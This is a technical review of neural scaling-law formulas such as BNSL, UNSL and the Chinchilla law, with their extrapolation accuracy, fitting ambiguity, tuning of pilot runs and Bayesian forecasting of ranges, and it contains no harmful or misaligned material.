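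The Akaike information criterion offers another way to test whether a break justifies its extra constants, because it rewards a close fit but penalises each added constant. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used it to compare formulas. A power law with one break, its width fixed at f = 1 and with no floor, best described the effect of more data, while a power law with a floor best described the effect of more parameters. The criterion measures how well a formula describes the existing points, so this result supports the break more as a description than as a forecast.

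### Several inputs at once

Developers usually change model size, data and training time together. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended BNSL to several inputs. Their unified neural scaling law, or UNSL, begins with a version of the broken power law in which the inputs multiply each other. With two inputs and one break it is

K = b x_1^(-p_1) x_2^(-p_2) (1 + (x_1^(q_1) x_2^(q_2) / d)^(1/f))^(-f)

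The exponents p_1 and p_2 apply before the break. After it, for positive f, they increase by q_1 and q_2. The break occurs where x_1^(q_1) x_2^(q_2) = d. For example, if q_1 = q_2 = 0.5 and d = 10^6, the break occurs where x_1 x_2 = 10^12, so a model with 10^6 parameters would reach it at 10^6 training examples, and one with 10^8 parameters at 10^4. On logarithmic axes, the break is a line for two inputs and a plane for three.

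UNSL then adds terms for particular effects:

- **Bottlenecks.** Each input can have a curve of its own, which sets the error that remains when that input is fixed and all the others are ideal. Near the lowest achievable error, the formula reduces to a floor plus one power law per input, as in Rosenfeld's additive core.
- **Upper limits.** To cap a quantity R at a, the formula replaces it with 1/(1/R + 1/a). This is close to R when R is small and close to a when R is large.
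- **Hyperparameters.** Another term grows when a setting such as the learning rate is too high. Its upper limit is often the guessing level.
- **Overfitting.** A further term matters when the model trains on the same data more than once. Its upper limit can be well above the guessing level, because an overfitted model can do worse than guess.

The formula now models an error that turns upward as the sum of a falling and a rising power law, b x^(-c) + g x^h. This is the same as a BNSL break with f = 1/(c + h), so the two exponents determine the sharpness of the turn, which is no longer a free constant. Every upward turn examined reportedly seemed to have this shape.

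UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks (61%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89%). It was compared with the Chinchilla law, Muennighoff and colleagues' extension of that law to repeated data, and three simplified versions of UNSL. The simplified versions are the harder test, because the extended Chinchilla law has no upper limit at the level of random guessing and did very badly on image tasks. The table shows the RMSLE on the three datasets in which model size, dataset size and training length all varied.

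| Formula | ImageNet | Birds | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law for repeated data | 0.254 | 0.265 | 0.062 |
| Multi-input breaks only | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| With a floor and bottlenecks | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| With upper limits and hyperparameters | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Full UNSL | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

The error falls or stays level with each added piece of structure because the added terms make the expected shapes easy to express with few constants. Greater flexibility doesn't explain the improvement, since the simplified versions, given an unlimited number of breaks, can provably approximate exactly the same curves as the full formula.

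That proof doesn't cover formulas with a limited number of breaks, which are the ones people fit. A separate experiment compared UNSL with a version that had only a floor, bottlenecks and breaks, giving both the same number of constants. The inputs were the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the number of training steps for a small network. UNSL's error was 8% lower on the fitted points and 37% lower on the held-out ones. This is good evidence that the right constraints help extrapolation more than flexibility does, though it comes from one small network.

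The constraints do not always help. On nine of the 21 image tasks with only two inputs, one of the simplified versions was more accurate than UNSL. For one mixer on the Birds dataset, the version with breaks alone had about half UNSL's error.

### Tests by other groups

Bryant and Liu reached a similar conclusion with a formula that has no breaks:

y = y_inf + (y_0 − y_inf) h/(1 + h), with h = a m^(-α) + b T^(-β) + c m^γ D^(-δ)

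Here m is the number of parameters, T the number of training examples seen including repeats, and D the number of different examples. The three terms in h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The last term grows with m, so for a fixed dataset, increasing the model beyond a certain size makes it perform worse.

This formula has eight free constants, one fewer than a BNSL with two breaks. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. On the Chinchilla data, its RMSLE for the runs that used the most compute was 0.008, while BNSL and M4 both had 0.067. Much of that gap arises because BNSL and M4 were each given a single input in these tests, so they could not separate the effects of model size, data and repetition. Bryant and Liu did not test UNSL, which has separate inputs for all three.

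*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) compared BNSL and UNSL with simpler formulas on models that predict how a robot's camera view will change after a sequence of actions. It fitted each formula to the lowest error at each compute budget for models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the results for models of 4 and 8 billion.

| Formula | Error on real-robot data | Error on simulated data |
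|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor (M2) | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| BNSL, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| UNSL, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |

BNSL's error was half that of M2, which suggests that the exponent changes over this range. UNSL did worse than BNSL on both datasets. Compute was the only input, so most of UNSL's extra structure did not apply.

The most accurate formula, a second-order power law, had only four constants. Its exponent changes steadily with the logarithm of x, without a break. On the real-robot data, the fitted constants imply an exponent of about 0.2 at 10^20 operations and 0.4 at 10^22. The exponent reaches zero near 10^18 operations, and below that the formula predicts that error rises with compute. This does not affect the forecast, because the smallest training run used 2 × 10^19 operations, but it means the formula can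 describe only part of the curve.

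## How far a fit to small runs can be trusted

Developers planning a large training run may need a forecast at hundreds of times the compute of their pilot runs, but most tests of these formulas cover only a single doubling. Over longer extrapolations, small uncertainties in the fitted constants have a larger effect on the forecast, and the curve may bend in a way that isn't visible in the pilot runs.

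### The floor and the exponent

In M2, the power law with a floor, a steep curve with a high floor can look almost the same as a gentler curve with a low one. For example, y = 0.30 + 0.70 x^(-0.4) and y = 0.155 + 0.845 x^(-0.3) agree at x = 1 and x = 10, and differ by less than 2% in between. At x = 1,000, the first gives 0.344 and the second 0.261.

For the vision transformer studied by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, an exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 18 times as many images with an exponent of 0.24, but fewer than 6 times as many with 0.40. The value of 0.40 still needs an independent test on other runs, because it came from comparing candidate exponents on the runs of one to two billion images.

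In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined how much the floor varies from one set of pilot runs to another. They fitted the Chinchilla law to language models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to check their choice of method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each of the four small sizes, they tried more than 800 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and five other training settings. The fit used the lowest loss they found for each model size and amount of data.

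The resulting law predicted the 268-million-parameter models accurately. These models had 8 times as many parameters as the largest in the fit and, because data grew in proportion, needed about 64 times the compute. But when Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples, each based on 128 runs at the four small sizes, the fitted floors varied widely. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it.

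An uncertain floor can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize the input to each layer (pre-norm) with transformers that normalize after adding the layer's output (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm because it did better near the sizes they trained and was easier to tune.

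### Poorly tuned small models

The same experiments show how much a forecast depends on tuning the pilot runs. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also cut the mean squared error on the test models by 98%.

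The effect of a measurement error on the forecast depends on the model size at which it occurs. Suppose we fit a straight line on log-log axes to the losses at four model sizes, each double the last, and extrapolate to eight times the largest size. The table shows how the forecast changes if the measured loss at one size is 1% too high.

| Size with the mistake | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
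| Smallest | −1.1% |
| Second | −0.2% |
| Third | +0.7% |
| Largest | +1.6% |

Incomplete tuning always leaves the loss too high. If the smallest models are the worst tuned, this error makes the fitted line too steep, and the loss forecast for the large model can be too low.

Lourie and colleagues use this reasoning to decide how many runs to spend at each size. They estimate that the error left after M random trials shrinks as M^(-2/γ), where γ is the number of settings, or combinations of settings, that really affect the loss. Doubling the number of trials cuts the error by 75% if γ is 1, but by only 29% if γ is 4. In their experiments γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so small models, which take the least compute to train, need the most trials. They have not yet tested the full allocation method in practice.

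### Many curves that fit equally well

Even with well-tuned runs, the fitting procedure may not find the best curve. The standard Chinchilla procedure runs a local search from each point on a grid to minimize a Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to about 0.1% and linear beyond that, which reduces the influence of outliers. A local search can get stuck at a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. A finer grid usually helps, but on runs from Meta's Llama 3 report, 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125.

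*Ambiguous Fits* offers an alternative called branch and bound, which can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It works as follows:

1. Rewrite the constants so that raising any of them raises the predicted loss for every fitted run or leaves it unchanged. For example, the data term a n^(-α) becomes C r^s, where C is the value of the term at the smallest n, r = e^(-α), and s is the logarithm of n divided by the smallest n.
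2. Take a "box", which is a range of values for each constant. Setting every constant to its lowest value gives the lowest prediction for each run, and setting every constant to its highest value gives the highest.
3. Compare these limits with the measured losses. If a measured loss lies outside them, every curve in the box must miss it by at least that distance. Together, these unavoidable misses give a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
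4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat.
5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

One variant of the method maps all the near-best fits, and another finds the highest and lowest forecasts among them.

The study applied the method to four published sets of between 81 and 149 language-model runs. With 3,125 starting points, the standard procedure ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss. The study then searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one but gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 on one set of runs and 146 on another, with the other two in between. These ranges come from local search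 because branch and bound was too slow to prove them for a law with five constants, so the true ranges could be wider but not narrower.

The differences in loss are much smaller than these differences in compute. For example, the local slope on log-log axes near a floor might be 0.02, in which case a 14-fold difference in compute would correspond to a difference of about 5% in loss, and a 146-fold difference to about 10%. The difference in compute matters to a developer choosing a budget to reach a given loss, while the difference in loss matters to one predicting the result of a run with a fixed budget.

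A synthetic example in the same study, with ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations and 2% noise, gives both figures. Two M2 curves whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12% implied a 75-fold difference in compute at 300 times the training range. Across all curves within 1% of the best fitting loss, the predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

Better optimization removes only part of this spread, by ruling out curves that matched the standard fit only because that fit was poor. The ambiguity remained even though the better of the two synthetic curves was provably within 0.02% of the lowest possible fitting loss. Narrowing the spread further requires better data, such as larger or less noisy runs.

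The range is also only reliable if the formula is right. The synthetic points came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. At 300 times the training range, that curve gives a loss of about 0.045, well below the predicted range of 0.120 to 0.239. M2 has no break, so it wrongly adds a floor to fit the gentler slope, as do all the near-best fits.

### Breaks beyond the data

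In that example, the break was inside the fitted range. When a sharp break lies beyond that range, the small runs contain almost no information about the curve after it. Caballero and colleagues measured this limit by training a transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. BNSL extrapolated accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times as many as at the break.

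They then repeated the exercise on a simulated curve with no noise, which shows the most that averaging over more training runs could help. The fit still needed points at 415 examples or more. Averaging therefore lowered the requirement from 720 examples to about where the break occurs, but the fit still could not forecast the drop from the flat part of the curve.

The BNSL formula shows why averaging repeated runs helps so little. For a sharp break with f = 0.1, where the exponent rises by 1, the curve at half the scale of the break lies only about 0.01% below the first power law. If individual runs vary by 1%, averaging about 10,000 runs at that scale would reduce the standard error to 0.01%, which is still as large as the difference to be detected.

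Once some runs are past the break where a sudden gain in ability begins, a fitted curve can predict how the improvement will continue. Before then, a smooth forecast is poor evidence that no sudden gain is coming, however closely it matches the existing runs.

### Scores on downstream tasks

Sudden changes are a particular problem for downstream scores, which measure a model on tasks other than its pretraining objective. Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly, while a downstream score can stay flat and then jump, get worse with scale, or get worse and then recover. In a 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho, cited by Lourie and colleagues, as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably. Choosing a different score can smooth out some of these irregularities, but not all.

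In the benchmarks of Caballero and colleagues, BNSL predicted pretraining loss more accurately than downstream performance, even over a single doubling of scale. For a language model with 262 million parameters, it predicted the pretraining loss with an RMSLE of 0.0008. On ten downstream test curves for models of the same size, its RMSLE was between 0.0027 and 0.0113, or 3 to 14 times as large. The comparison is rough, because a loss and an error rate can change by very different amounts over the same range. Its prediction errors on image tasks varied much more, from below 0.004 on one ImageNet curve to 0.21 on one Caltech101 curve.

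Caballero and colleagues also report successful downstream forecasts over much longer distances, including one at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. These cases show that long extrapolations can work, but they do not contradict the 39% figure, because a collection of successes does not show how often a forecast made in advance would fail. The GPT-3 examples also each rest on only seven fitted model sizes.

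One way around the problem is to forecast the pretraining loss and then infer downstream scores from it. Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss had similar scores on several multiple-choice tasks. If the pretraining data stays the same, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the matching scores with less compute. This is enough to choose between designs, but not to predict the scores of a much larger model, because the relationship between loss and score can bend sharply beyond the observed range. It also changes with the pretraining data.

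### Checking a forecast

The most direct way to check an extrapolation is to hold out the largest runs, provided they are far enough above the runs used in the fit. The Delphi suite, one of the four sets of runs in *Ambiguous Fits*, has 81 smaller runs that use up to 3.6 × 10^20 operations and seven held-out runs that extend to 10^23, about 275 times as many.

If developers use held-out runs to choose a formula or decide which points to discard, they need another set of runs for the final test. Lourie and colleagues noticed that their shortest training runs fitted the law poorly, and dropping the runs with the two smallest amounts of data improved the predictions at 67 and 134 million parameters. They could still test the result fairly on the 268-million-parameter models, which had played no part in the decision.

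Plotting the residuals, the differences between measured and fitted losses, can reveal that a formula has the wrong shape. If the formula is right, the residuals should scatter around zero with no pattern. If they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the data curves in a way the formula misses. A steady drift in the residuals of the largest runs is especially worrying, since those runs are closest in scale to the one being forecast.

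Repeating some runs with different random seeds shows how much of the scatter is noise. In the four sets of runs used in *Ambiguous Fits*, each point comes from a single training run. Without an estimate of the noise, it is hard to tell whether a curve that fits 1% worse than the best is really less plausible. For the same reason, the proven range of near-best fits is not a confidence interval.

### Forecasting a range

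A developer can also report a range of likely results instead of a single curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* does this with a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, following M3 or M4. Others have up to three breaks, and some show double descent. All include random noise.

During training, the network receives the first part of a curve and learns to assign high probability to the points that follow. Given a real set of small runs and a larger value of x, it outputs a probability for each of 1,000 intervals of possible error. The median is the forecast, and the spread measures its uncertainty. The user does not have to choose a formula or a number of breaks.

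The table compares the RMSLE of this method with two fitted formulas.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks and small language models (44) | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Training curves of large language models (192) | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The network had the lowest average error in all four groups, but M4 was more accurate on the pretraining loss of language models, with an error of 0.0009 compared with the network's 0.0013. These curves are simple, and training on complicated shapes may make the network less accurate on them. Adding curves with a rising section to the training data cut the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033 but raised it on the language group from 0.015 to 0.019.

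The stated probabilities are less reliable than the median forecasts. The study measured the squared gap between the network's confidence and how often the true value fell within the matching range, and the averages were between 0.05 and 0.11, a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points. Some of this gap may arise because errors on the same curve tend to go in the same direction. Even so, a 90% range from this network may not contain the true value 90% of the time. The alternatives tested were worse calibrated on three of the four groups.

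The ranges are also designed to leave out unforeseen breaks. When a curve in the training data had several falling segments, the network's input always included part of the last one. The researchers considered a break after a falling segment too hard to predict, and expected that allowing for one would make the ranges too wide to be useful. Unlike BNSL, the network does learn that a rising error will eventually fall again.

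Uncertainty estimates can also help choose the next run. In another experiment, a version of the network started with four points from each curve and was repeatedly given the point where its forecast was least certain. Its predictions for the remaining points improved steadily and were better overall than those from the fitted formulas with uncertainty estimates added.
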